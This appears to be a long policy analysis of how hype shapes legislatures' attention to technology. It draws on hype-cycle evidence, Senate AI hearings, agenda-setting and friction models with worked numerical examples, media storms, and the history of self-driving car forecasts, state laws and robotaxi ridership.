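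Fenn meant the chart as a warning to buyers, but *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* recounts how it later became a guide for deciding when to buy. Gartner now invites clients to decide, based on how much risk they will accept, whether to move early, insist on a cost-benefit analysis or wait.

### Whether technologies follow the curve

The evidence that technologies follow the hype cycle is thin. Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen (2020), in *Picking the ICT technology winners*, analysed 151 technologies, and *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* cites their work as showing that most pass through all five stages. But their data were Gartner's own charts from 2008 to 2017. Gartner's analysts had placed every technology on a curve they had already drawn, so the study can show how Gartner changed those placements but little about the technologies themselves.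 *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) reported that researchers had been "scarcely successful" in verifying the cycle by experiment. Its mathematical model produces similar curves, which makes the pattern plausible but doesn't show that it is common.

Michael Mullany, an investor, reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well." *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post, draws several lessons from this review, including that major technologies can go unnoticed even while they are becoming mainstream. Gartner's analysts concede that this happened with smartphones, which they use as a cautionary tale for new recruits.

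The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's analysis and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle. Cloud computing and social media spread without a bust. Carbon nanotubes and home 3D printing boomed, then faded and had not come back. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten never rose again. If the other four in ten are the fifth that completed the cycle, only about half of all the technologies reached the trough. These figures also depend on Gartner's placements, but evidence against the curve is more convincing when it comes from Gartner, which drew the curve.

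David Gerard, a critic of blockchain, writes that advocates of failed technologies like the hype cycle because it implies that their success is inevitable. A lobbyist can describe a decade of disappointing results as the trough and ask a committee for patience, though on The Economist's figures most technologies that enter the trough do not recover.

Gartner's hype cycle chart is also hard to prove wrong. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that in August 2024 Gartner placed generative AI just past the peak and heading for the trough. Anyone who thinks it got there can cite McKinsey's latest survey, in which the share of companies reporting an effect on profit was flat, while anyone who disagrees can cite how many businesses have adopted it. Nobody can settle the argument because the axis has no unit. The Economist's article doubted that AI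 had much to offer the wider economy, and use has spread a good deal since, so even a sound base rate is only a starting point for judging a single technology.

### Press, pressure groups and Congress

Journalists gain readers from bold headlines. Funk gives the example of a 2018 BBC article titled "Why you have (probably) already bought your last car". Companies also pay for articles that look like news. A dozen articles may rest on one press release, so a committee's staff can trace a story to its first source and check whether anyone other than the seller has confirmed it.

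Interest groups then carry the claim into the legislature, sometimes with suggested wording, as the blockchain industry did with its toolkit for state legislators. Disclosure rules can reveal who pays them, but sincere believers exaggerate too. Funk gives the examples of libertarians who love cryptocurrency and environmentalists who love electric vehicles, and says many such groups care more about their goals than about cost or feasibility. Legislators can check believers' claims better by asking the people who would pay for the technology or lose work because of it than by relying on disclosure.

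In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether the public, the press or Congress leads the others in talking about AI. The data, from 2017 to 2019, are 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff counted them by week and noted which discussed innovation, ethics or competition between countries. The table shows how much one group's output rose, compared with its weekly average, alongside a typical upswing (one standard deviation) in another's.

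| Leader and follower | All AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, then Congress | 22%* | 20%* | 13% | 4% |
| *New York Times*, then Congress | 13%* | 18%* | 14% | 4% |
| Congress, then public | 2%* | 2%* | 3% | 1% |
| Congress, then *New York Times* | 9%* | 9%* | 6% | 1% |

*An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely (less than a 5% chance) if there were no real link.*

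Public attention to AI seems to lead congressional attention, and Congress barely affects the public's. A second model, which followed all three groups over the following weeks, gave similar results, with public posts explaining 9 to 10% of the variation in what Congress posted. An earlier study of 100 policy topics found no such lead by the general public, so AI may be unusual.

The 22% rise amounts to only about one and a half extra posts a week from the whole of Congress, and posting takes even less effort than a speech. An outside event may also have prompted both the public and Congress to post in the same week. The "public" here means people who used the hashtag #AI, many of whom probably worked in the industry or sold something to it. Schiff acknowledges that they were unlikely to resemble the academics and campaigners who specialise in AI ethics. The result is therefore compatible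 with promoters leading Congress, which would explain why talk of innovation carried over most clearly.

Ethics rose from almost nothing to about half of congressional posts on AI in three years, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% of the public's. Members probably picked up the subject from sources other than the public, perhaps from specialists. The data end before ChatGPT appeared, so the pattern may have changed since.

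### Six Senate hearings on AI

A committee chooses whose claims it hears at a hearing. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The subcommittee heard 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the statements into themes, looking for assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared.

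Of the 21 witnesses listed in Leach's paper, 13 (62%) had a present or past tie to the technology industry. That is a majority, but it supports a milder claim than Leach's that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry. Eight of the 13 are listed under the technology industry alone, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft. The other five include a former OpenAI employee invited to the hearing on insiders' perspectives. The remaining eight witnesses were four academics, three representatives of news and broadcasting, and New Hampshire's secretary of state. Nobody spoke for a trade union, although several hearings touched on work that AI might replace.

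Leach found three shared assumptions: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it are defending American values, especially against China. The clearest evidence concerns the benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification.

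At the same hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that successfully building AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the American stock market and complains that Russell did not give the evidence for it. Russell has explained elsewhere that a figure of this size is the present value of giving everyone on Earth a rich-country standard of living. It therefore measures what total success would be worth and does not account for how likely success is. A senator could have established this by asking Russell how he calculated the figure.

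The evidence that senators learned these assumptions from industry is weaker. Leach quotes both NVIDIA's William Dally and Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Nor did every witness share the assumptions. At the hearing where Blumenthal said that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, two of the three witnesses, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed a letter calling for one.

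The paper rests on one researcher's reading of selected passages. It doesn't count how often senators pushed back, or test whether the hearings changed any bill. Leach also maintains that the promised capabilities are unproven, and quotes critics who think the technology will never live up to them. That is also a forecast, and the Olympiad results suggest treating it with caution. Whatever AI has done since, a senator who dropped Altman's qualification in 2023 was misreporting what anyone knew at the time.

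As a simple check, staff could record each claim with its date and original conditions, then compare that record with the findings at the front of any draft bill. The findings are the last place where anyone can easily restore missing conditions. A claim that appears there without them may determine what the bill covers, and later readers may cite it as something Congress established.

### Exaggerated fears

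Exaggerated dangers reach legislators by the same route, and the people who pass them on can also gain. Newspapers get readers, campaign groups get donations, and some firms sell protection. At the Senate hearing on election deepfakes (faked recordings of real people), at least two witnesses ran companies that sell tools for detecting them. Their warnings may have been sound, but they had an interest in making the problem seem large, just as Altman had an interest in making the benefits seem large.

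The historian Lee Vinsel argued in a 2021 essay that critics of technology often repeat sellers' claims but present them as dangers. For example, a company may tell advertisers that its data let it steer what people buy, and a critic may warn the public that the company can steer what people think, without either showing that the steering works. Vinsel calls this "criti-hype" and points out that academics benefit from it, because money and attention flow to research on whatever seems about to transform society.

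This is a particular hazard for a committee that tries to be fair by inviting one enthusiast and one critic. The witnesses will disagree about whether the technology is good, and members may conclude that whatever the witnesses agree on, such as how powerful it is, must be true. The obvious remedy is to ask both witnesses for evidence that the technology works as described. Vinsel's argument has limits, though, because a seller's claim can be accurate. People who took AI companies at their word in 2022 would have done better on the Olympiad question than the superforecasters did.

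The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives a more sweeping account of exaggerated fear in *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023), which presents a "tech panic cycle" from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. At first only inventors and experts know about a new tool, and a few doomsayers raise the alarm. Then the fear spreads through the media, and politicians repeat it in hearings and draft bills until it reaches the "height of hysteria". The public then adopts the tool, the fears fade, and everyone eventually worries about something else. The Center drew the pattern from printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. It advised policymakers to pause any new law aimed at generative AI until the last stage.

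Technology companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft have helped to fund ITIF, and its advice suited them, which is a reason to check the argument. All three cases are fears that faded, so the study could not have found a fear that turned out to be right. The hype cycle is similarly skewed toward technologies that recovered, because people remember those. The last stage of the panic cycle also comes only after events have discredited the fears, so if the fears are correct, a legislature following the advice would wait indefinitely.

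In the same release, ITIF named cybersecurity threats and intellectual property as real risks of generative AI that the panic was drawing attention away from. A committee could act on this claim about misallocated attention without accepting the pause.

### When the alarm is justified

Patricia Hunt's supposedly alarmist warning about bisphenol A gained support in 2011, when the European Union banned the chemical from baby bottles. Leach recounts an older case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that let large farms pick their crop quickly with few workers, and an estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. A farmworkers' organisation sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests, and many people dismissed the critics as "antitechnology".

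The farmworkers agreed that the harvester worked, but objected to who paid for it and who lost by it. They had not exaggerated anything, so a committee that sorts witnesses into enthusiasts and alarmists has no category for their objection. The committee can avoid this mistake by asking whether a witness disputes what the technology does or how people should share its costs and losses, because only claims about what the technology does can be hype.

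Hype can also be useful, because it can fund networks that the public keeps after investors lose their money. The Economist reports that Britain's 19th-century railway mania ended in a crash, after which the companies used the capital they had raised to build lines across the country. The dotcom crash of 2000 brought down 135 big internet companies, but telecoms firms had already laid the fibre-optic cables that later carried the internet.

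Political excitement about a technology can also produce something of lasting use, as the year-2000 work did for emergency managers, but it does so less reliably than the railway boom did. A company that raises money in a boom usually has to build something with it, while a committee can hold six hearings on a subject and produce only transcripts.

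## How legislatures turn signals into attention

A claim that reaches a committee competes with everything else its members hear that week. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that legislators are rarely short of information. Agencies, lobbyists, scientists and journalists press it on them, because anyone who stays silent leaves the subject to a rival. Legislators lack the time and concentration to take it all in.

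In Jones and Baumgartner's theory of disproportionate information processing, governments neglect most signals for years and then respond to a few of them all at once. A signal is any news that might call for action, such as accident figures, complaints or a frightening headline. The theory could explain how the same legislature can act too early on one technology and too late on another.

### Many indicators or one

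Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, an article from the same year, start with an ideal decision maker who watches many indicators of a problem. This person multiplies each indicator (I) by a weight (w) for its relevance and reliability, and adds up the results:

L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

Policy then changes in proportion to L. Real decision makers, they argue, tend to focus on one indicator and neglect the rest until events make that impossible. American policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison before the photographs appeared, but they treated it as irrelevant. The photographs added little information, but they led policymakers to give the subject more weight.

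These two ways of deciding should produce different patterns of change. A sum of many independent influences of similar size tends towards the bell-shaped normal curve, in which moderate changes are common and huge ones very rare. Kurtosis measures how far extreme cases pull a set of changes away from that shape. It is the average of the fourth power of each change's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a committee's number of hearings on a subject stays the same in 98 years out of 100, rises by ten in one year and falls by ten in another, the kurtosis is 50.

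Jones and Baumgartner generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators and distorted them so that none followed a normal curve. When all five had equal weight, the kurtosis of the sum was 2.94, very close to the normal curve's 3. When one had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, it was 5.65.

The second result depends partly on the distribution of the dominant indicator, because the sum takes on its shape. A decision maker who relied mostly on a normally distributed indicator would produce normally distributed changes, a possibility that Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge but attribute to luck. Giving one indicator most of the weight is also sometimes justified. In the Y2K case, the late tests of embedded chips deserved far more weight than the old projections.

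### Adding friction

Even legislators who weigh the evidence well must get a response through their institution. They have to find a slot on the calendar, win over colleagues and, for a law, secure enough votes. Jones and Baumgartner treat these obstacles as friction, which holds back the response to a weak signal and lets a strong one through. Their model has three settings:

- C is the threshold that a signal must exceed to get a full response.
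- λ (lambda) is the share of a signal that gets a response when it is below the threshold.
- β (beta) makes every response larger or smaller than the signal behind it.

Each year the legislature faces a signal, S, which combines that year's news with any unanswered signal from earlier years. If S is above a threshold, C, the response is βS. Otherwise the response is λβS, and the unanswered part of the signal carries over to the next year. News in the opposite direction reduces the carry-over, so a problem can fade.

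Suppose a harmful technology has five indicators: injuries, complaints, lawsuits, expert reports and press coverage. Each equals 1 every year, so the signal is 1 a year however the legislature weights them. Let C be 3, λ be 0.2 and β be 1. In the first year the legislature responds with 0.20 and carries over 0.80. In the second year it faces 1.80, responds with 0.36 and carries over 1.44. The total passes C in the fifth year, when the legislature responds in full.

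Now add a harmless technology that is hyped only in year two. Press coverage jumps to 5 and the other four indicators stay at 0. A legislature that weighted all five equally would see a signal of 1, well below the threshold. One that has come to rely mainly on the press, with a weight of 0.8, sees a signal of 4 and responds at once.

| Year | Harmful technology: news plus carry-over | Response | Harmless technology: signal | Response |
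|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 3.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 5.00 | | 4.00 |

The legislature's total response to the harmful technology is 5, equal to the total signal, but two thirds of it comes in the last year. By the end of year four, the harmless technology has had 4.00 units of attention and the harmful one 1.64. The five-year totals make the response to the harmful technology look roughly right, but most of it came too late for the people injured in the first four years.

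The harmless technology crosses the threshold first because crossing depends on a signal's strength, whether or not the signal is true. Like a simple count of hearings, the model does not distinguish promotional from protective attention.

A weaker danger can fare even worse, because it may never trigger a full response. Suppose the harmful technology's signal were 0.5 a year. The carry-over would grow more slowly each year, and the total would approach 2.5 but never reach the threshold of 3. Yearly responses would rise towards 0.5, so the legislature would eventually keep pace with new signals, but it would never clear a backlog worth four years of them. With these settings, no steady signal of 0.6 or less triggers a full response. If λ were zero, so that the legislature did nothing below the threshold, the same danger would cross it in the seventh year. Small responses can therefore keep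 the total below the threshold and put off a full response indefinitely.

The settings in this example are illustrative. Jones and Baumgartner also chose their values to see what patterns friction produces, rather than estimating them from a particular legislature. The model follows one subject at a time, so a burst of attention to the harmless technology doesn't reduce attention to the harmful one. In a real committee, the two would compete for the same staff.

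### Budgets and parliamentary questions

Jones and Baumgartner's main evidence is the American federal budget. They pooled the yearly percentage changes in its spending categories from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The typical programme grew by about 4% a year. Compared with a normal curve, far more changes were close to the typical one, fewer were moderate and more were very large. They cite studies that found similar patterns in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

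They then ran the friction model for a million periods on signals drawn from a normal curve. Without friction, the responses followed the same curve. Raising the threshold, or lowering the partial response, produced the tall peak and long tails of the budget data. Real budgets were more extreme than the simulated ones, and they attribute the difference to the imitation and excitement that the model leaves out.

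Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010), in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, tried to measure that imitation in Belgium in the 1990s. They compared 10,555 parliamentary questions from twelve parties with 180,265 news items from nine newspapers and television channels, all sorted into 25 issues. They measured spikiness with L-kurtosis, which is about 0.125 for a normal curve and approaches 1 for the most extreme patterns. Parliament averaged 0.757 and the media averaged 0.606.

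They then removed the changes in attention that friction or imitation could explain and measured what was left. They identified friction by how much attention depended on its own past and on the time since its last surge, and imitation by how much each party or outlet followed the others.

| What they removed | Parliament | Media |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.757 | 0.606 |
| Imitation | 0.636 | 0.559 |
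| Friction | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| Both | 0.446 | 0.443 |

Friction explained more of the spikiness than imitation did in both parliament and the media, though imitation mattered more in the media. This difference is plausible because a member of parliament needs the party's consent to ask a question, while an editor can copy a rival's story the same evening. Removing both friction and imitation still left the figures far above 0.125, which means much of the spikiness has some other cause.

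The friction result may also be overstated. The measure of time since the last surge resets to zero when a surge occurs. If it resets in the same week, as the equations seem to imply, it partly records the surges it is supposed to explain.

### Media storms

A media storm is a sudden rush of coverage of one story that lasts well beyond the usual few days. In the friction model, such a signal is the most likely to cross a threshold because it is strong and arrives all at once.

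Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023), in *When it Rains, it Pours*, searched 4.2 million online articles from April 2020 to December 2021. They counted a story as a storm if coverage lasted at least a week and at least five outlets each gave it 3% or more of their output over three days. They found 98 storms, which on average lasted 15 days and drew in 76 outlets. Coverage most often peaked on the first day. The storm's wider topic also gained 1.1 percentage points of coverage, not counting the storm's own articles.

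Fifteen days is hardly enough time to organise a good hearing, let alone draft a bill. But legislatures can anticipate some storms. Of the 13 that peaked late, eight led up to an expected event such as a verdict, an election or a vote in Congress.

Litterer and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that a news story influences the congressional agenda more when it is part of a storm. *The political agenda-setting effect of media storms* supports this for Belgium's federal parliament between 2001 and 2008. Storms drew more political reaction than a random sample of other stories, including more bills and more mentions by the prime minister. But few of the bills were new. Politicians mostly used the storms to speed up, or draw attention to, legislation already under way.

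Politicians also choose which news to act on, as *Politicians’ selection* emphasises. Vliegenthart and Walgrave's *When the media matter for politics* reports that the media's influence on the Belgian parliament depended on a party's size, whether it was in government and whether voters associated it with the issue. A burst of news coverage about a technology may therefore draw little reaction if no party sees the technology as its own issue.

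The size of a media storm can also fail to match the severity of the problem it covers. In 1994, crime topped American polls on the "most important problem" for the first time, even though crime was falling. Loo's *Creating a Crime Wave* attributes this change to an unprecedented wave of news coverage. Storms also crowd out other subjects. They reduced the variety of issues in daily coverage during Canada's 2015 federal election, according to *Raining on the parties’ parade*.

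### After the peak

The friction model assumes that a full response clears the backlog. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs gave a gloomier account, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, quotes at length. Downs argued that public interest in most domestic problems passes through five stages:

1. The problem exists, and perhaps alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention.
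2. Some dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that the problem can be solved quickly.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue reaches the second stage.
5. The problem remains, largely unsolved, with occasional returns of interest.

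Downs wrote that conditions are usually worst in the first stage, so the public often becomes alarmed after the worst has passed. He thought a problem was likely to follow this course if it hurt a minority, if the arrangements behind it benefited a majority or a powerful few, and if it wasn't exciting in itself. The tomato harvester fits this description well because it put farmworkers out of work and benefited large farms, and the job losses were dull to watch on television.

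Downs argued that the agencies and programmes governments set up at the peak of the cycle usually survive it. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested this using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards than before.

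The direction of that result is more reliable than its size. Their "1970s" ran until the middle of 1982 and their "1930s" began in 1933, which favours the later period. If the pattern holds for technology, a decision made in a few weeks of excitement can shape policy for decades. An office set up to promote a technology will probably still be promoting it after the public has lost interest.

What legislators do at the peak depends on what they have ready. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems, proposed solutions, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that a policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three. According to a Commons Library guide's summary of Kingdon's account, a new problem, a new government or a change in the national mood can open a window.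 It closes when people think the problem is fixed, the crisis passes, or nobody can agree on a single proposal.

This matches the Belgian finding that storms mostly speed up existing bills. In the worked example, the window for the harmless technology opens in year two, and its promoters are likely to have a bill ready because they have been seeking attention all along. The window for the harmful technology opens in year five. Legislators will then give it a great deal of attention, but they will have nothing to vote on unless somebody used the small responses of the first four years to draft a rule.

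### Objections

Jones and Baumgartner infer from the shape of budget changes that governments respond disproportionately. Several critics object that other processes produce the same shape. *Referee report for "Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective"*, a review of a later paper in the same tradition, simulated normally distributed changes in 19 budget categories and pooled them. When the average change rose over time, the pooled changes had a kurtosis between 50 and 100, even though the simulation included no neglect or overreaction.

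*Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* raises the related problem that measures of what governments respond to, such as public opinion surveys, vary more in some periods than in others. Suppose a programme's budget changes follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2% in a quiet decade and 20% in a turbulent one. If the average change is the same in both, the kurtosis for the two decades together is about 5.9, higher than the 5.65 that Jones and Baumgartner got from locking onto one indicator. Prange and Serritzlew go further in *Interdependence, Complexity, and Policy Punctuations*, suggesting that simple features of any budget are enough to explain the spikes.

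These objections seriously weaken the argument from shape alone, because several more ordinary explanations predict spiky budgets just as the theory does. Jones and Baumgartner offer better evidence by comparing institutions and reporting that spikiness increases with friction. Pooling would produce that ordering only if it happened to distort the results for high-friction institutions more.

Coding choices also affect the results. The Belgian parliament asked about 44 questions a week, fewer than four for each party, and the researchers divided them among 25 issues. In most weeks, then, a typical party asked nothing about a given issue, and a single question could lift that issue to a quarter of the party's attention. Broader categories would have made the parliament's attention look steadier. Litterer and colleagues' list of storms omits the death of George Floyd, one of the largest stories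 of the period, because their method discarded names that appeared in more than 20,000 articles and his appeared in more than 80,000.

More attention to an issue doesn't always mean more policy change. A media storm that only speeds up a bill may change little. By contrast, in an example from Peters and Hogwood, the US Army Corps of Engineers greatly changed its approach to the environment with no significant change in its structure.

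Finally, friction does some good, because a legislature without it would respond to every scare. The American system of separate powers deliberately makes hasty action difficult. In the worked example, a burst of hype with a signal of 2.9 would have received only 0.58 in attention in the first year because of the threshold, but the burst with a signal of 4 got through.

### What survives for technology policy

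Researchers have rarely tested the friction model directly on technology. Schiff's study of AI followed attention from the public to Congress, and another study counts speeches on AI in 33 parliaments, but neither estimates a threshold or a carry-over. A direct test would compare hearings and bills with a yearly measure of the harm a technology was doing, collected before anyone knew which harms would become famous, and few technologies have such a measure.

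Some of the theory still seems safe to use, namely that legislatures let problems accumulate and then respond in bursts, and that strong, sudden signals get more attention than steady ones. It is less certain how much of this is due to friction. A committee should not treat every burst as an overreaction, because sometimes the news has changed.

The delay probably does more harm with technology than in the worked example, because harm often grows as more people use a product. Suppose the signal starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, with the same settings as before. The legislature responds in full in year six, and 84% of its attention up to then comes in that year. By then the signal is 32 times as strong as at the start, and many more people and firms depend on the product.

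A committee cannot change how many votes a bill needs, but it can make it easier for a weak signal to get a staff memo or a short hearing. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* starts from the expectation that the public's priorities come through more clearly where friction is low. A lower threshold does let in more hype when a committee is fixated on press coverage. But if the legislature in the example gave its five indicators equal weight, it could halve its threshold to 1.5 and respond in full to the harmful technology in year two instead of year five. The hyped technology, with a signal of 1, would still fall short.

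## Self-driving cars: early laws and a late arrival

Most American states passed laws on self-driving cars without waiting for a scandal, while the cars were still experimental and carmakers were promising to have them on the road within about five years. The carmakers missed those dates. Driverless vehicles began to spread in 2024, as taxis in a few cities, and caused problems that the early laws had seldom addressed.

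Engineers describe driving automation using levels set by SAE International, a standards body. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions while a person stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs nobody at the wheel inside a defined area, such as a mapped part of a city, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. A promise of "self-driving cars by 2020" might mean any of the three, and the people who made such promises often didn't say which.

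### Promises with dates

General Motors showed visitors to the 1939 New York World's Fair a vision of highways with self-driving cars. In 2016 the technology researcher Jameson Wetmore remarked that at every point in the previous fifty years, someone had predicted that autonomous vehicles were twenty years away.

Forecasters began predicting a shorter wait for self-driving cars after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started holding races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant completed about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. A Stanford team won the next race, in 2005. Members of that team later joined Google, which revealed in 2010 that it was testing self-driving cars on public roads in California.

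*Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) collects the promises that followed. In 2013, Elon Musk expected Tesla to be making self-driving cars by 2016. General Motors planned to mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, and Ford planned the same by 2021. Lyft's president thought most of the company's rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years.

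In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues checked how predicted arrival dates for self-driving cars turned out. They searched four databases, read 633 articles and reports in full, and found 100 that gave a date for passenger cars. Most had copied the date from another source. After tracing the citations, the researchers were left with 43 sources containing 67 original predictions. An official who read several reports that agreed may therefore have seen the same forecast repeated.

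They also gathered 36 dated predictions that companies made between 2012 and 2022. Companies typically predicted four years ahead, compared with six for the published sources, which came mostly from research organisations and government agencies. Companies were most optimistic about the technology itself (a median of 1.5 years) and less so about cars for sale to the public (4.5 years).

By September 2022, no company's or public body's prediction of when mass deployment would happen had come true. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that companies had a financial reason for optimism, while outsiders lacked current data and extrapolated from products such as smartphones. The two groups' predictions differed by two years, which is small compared with the error they shared, so a legislator who consulted independent researchers instead of carmakers would have received much the same bad advice.

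The result depends on what counts as deployment. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened a taxi service with no driver to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so a forecast of some driverless service somewhere by 2020 would have been right. The researchers also marked two predictions for 2022 as missed three months before the year ended, and they did not choose the company predictions systematically. Even without these flaws, the boldest forecasts would still be wrong. In 2014 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, predicted that his son would never need a driving licence because self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2019.

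### Laws ahead of the cars

California, Florida, Michigan, Nevada and the District of Columbia were the first to pass laws on autonomous vehicles. Fifteen states enacted 18 bills on the subject in 2018, according to Rinehart. By July 2022, all but seven states had passed a law or issued an executive order. Agrawal and colleagues sorted these measures into six topics: task forces, insurance and liability, funding, commercial use, testing, and platoons of linked trucks.

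Much of this attention was promotional. Governors in twelve states issued executive orders, mostly to create committees and task forces, and the task forces were usually meant to promote the technology. Arizona set out to attract companies that were testing in California. Only four states committed money. Pennsylvania, for example, allowed up to $40 million in 2016 for self-driving technology and other "intelligent" transport systems.

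Some of the laws permitted testing that was already legal. Google's first tests in California needed no new statute because a person sat ready to take over. Agrawal and colleagues count 19 states with testing laws and infer that the others did not permit testing, but their own account of Google's tests shows that testing could be legal without such a law.

In *Technology Readiness Levels for Policy Making*, Pelaez uses the written records of state officials and consultants who advised legislatures to test whether hype affected these advisers. Pelaez divides a technology's progress into four stages (research, development, testing and deployment) and pairs each with a policy response. The responses get stricter as the technology matures, from monitoring to full-scale regulation. For example, a state with only test cars on its roads might license the testers and collect crash reports, but wait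 to write rules for a public taxi service until someone was close to running one.

Pelaez applied this framework to 829 recommendations in 62 state-level reports. Of the recommendations made in 2014–15, 40% suited a technology already in deployment, although the cars had reached only limited testing. The share fell to 24% in 2016–17. Pelaez concludes that advisers at first relied on the industry's projections, then became more realistic.

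The advisers look better when compared with the companies' predictions. Pelaez places the peak of industry hype in 2014–15, but only three of the 36 predictions that Agrawal and colleagues list date from those years, and 16 date from 2016 and 2017. If the list is representative, the advisers became more cautious while carmakers were making most of their promises. The later reports may instead have come from different states with more cautious advisers.

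The framework is weak for this purpose because it compares advice with the technology's stage when the advice is given. A rule that takes four years to write and enforce should suit the stage the technology will have reached by then. An adviser in 2015 who believed the carmakers' dates could therefore defend recommending deployment rules at once, though believing those dates was a mistake.

A technology can also be at several stages at once. In late 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix and planning tests with human drivers in Minneapolis, while no carmaker had met its own target dates for selling a driverless car to the public. A state needs to assess taxis, trucks and private cars separately on its own roads, because assigning a single stage to "autonomous vehicles" would be misleading.

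### The failed federal bills and the slump

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, and states regulate drivers, insurance and traffic. In 2016 the Department of Transportation issued a policy on automated vehicles, but it contained only unenforceable recommendations. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017. It would have barred states from setting their own design standards for self-driving cars and let manufacturers sell many more vehicles that did not meet existing federal standards, such as those requiring a steering wheel. A Senate counterpart cleared committee, but several senators thought its safety provisions were too weak, and it never reached a floor vote. Later attempts to pass a federal law also failed.

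In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was watching television on a phone, and investigators found that Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had moved test cars to Arizona in late 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a testing permit. Arizona attracted the cars by welcoming them, but its officials had little means of checking the risk they posed. Requiring a permit would have exposed the software fault only if the regulator had thought to ask about it.

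Funding then ran short. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. By then, investors had put at least $160 billion into self-driving technology. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet, and California suspended Cruise's permit.

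### The taxis arrive

Waymo kept operating, and Quartz reported that its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 100,000 by August. The table continues the series with figures from Waymo's Senate testimony, Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, and FutureSearch, which tracks the company's statements.

| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
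| August 2024 | More than 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in 22 months and then seemed to level off. In the spring of 2026, Waymo told reporters that it was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year. Its parent company, Alphabet, gave investors no weekly figure in July or October, and in mid-November Waymo was still describing the total as over half a million.

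Regulators' figures show that Waymo's growth in California has slowed but not stopped. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, a record but only 8% above April's peak. Ridership had fallen over the summer, after Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months.

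The slump misled sceptics much as the boom had misled enthusiasts. Agrawal and colleagues record a 2022 estimate from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that the necessary technology was 20 to 30 years away, but by 2025 Zoox was giving free driverless rides on the Las Vegas Strip. In September 2024 Rinehart described driverless cars as "slowly inching their way toward viability", and Waymo's ridership grew about fivefold in the next year and a half. Urmson, more cautious after his earlier forecast failed, came closer in 2019 when he spoke of perhaps thousands of self-driving vehicles on the road by 2024. Waymo alone had about 1,500 in May 2025.

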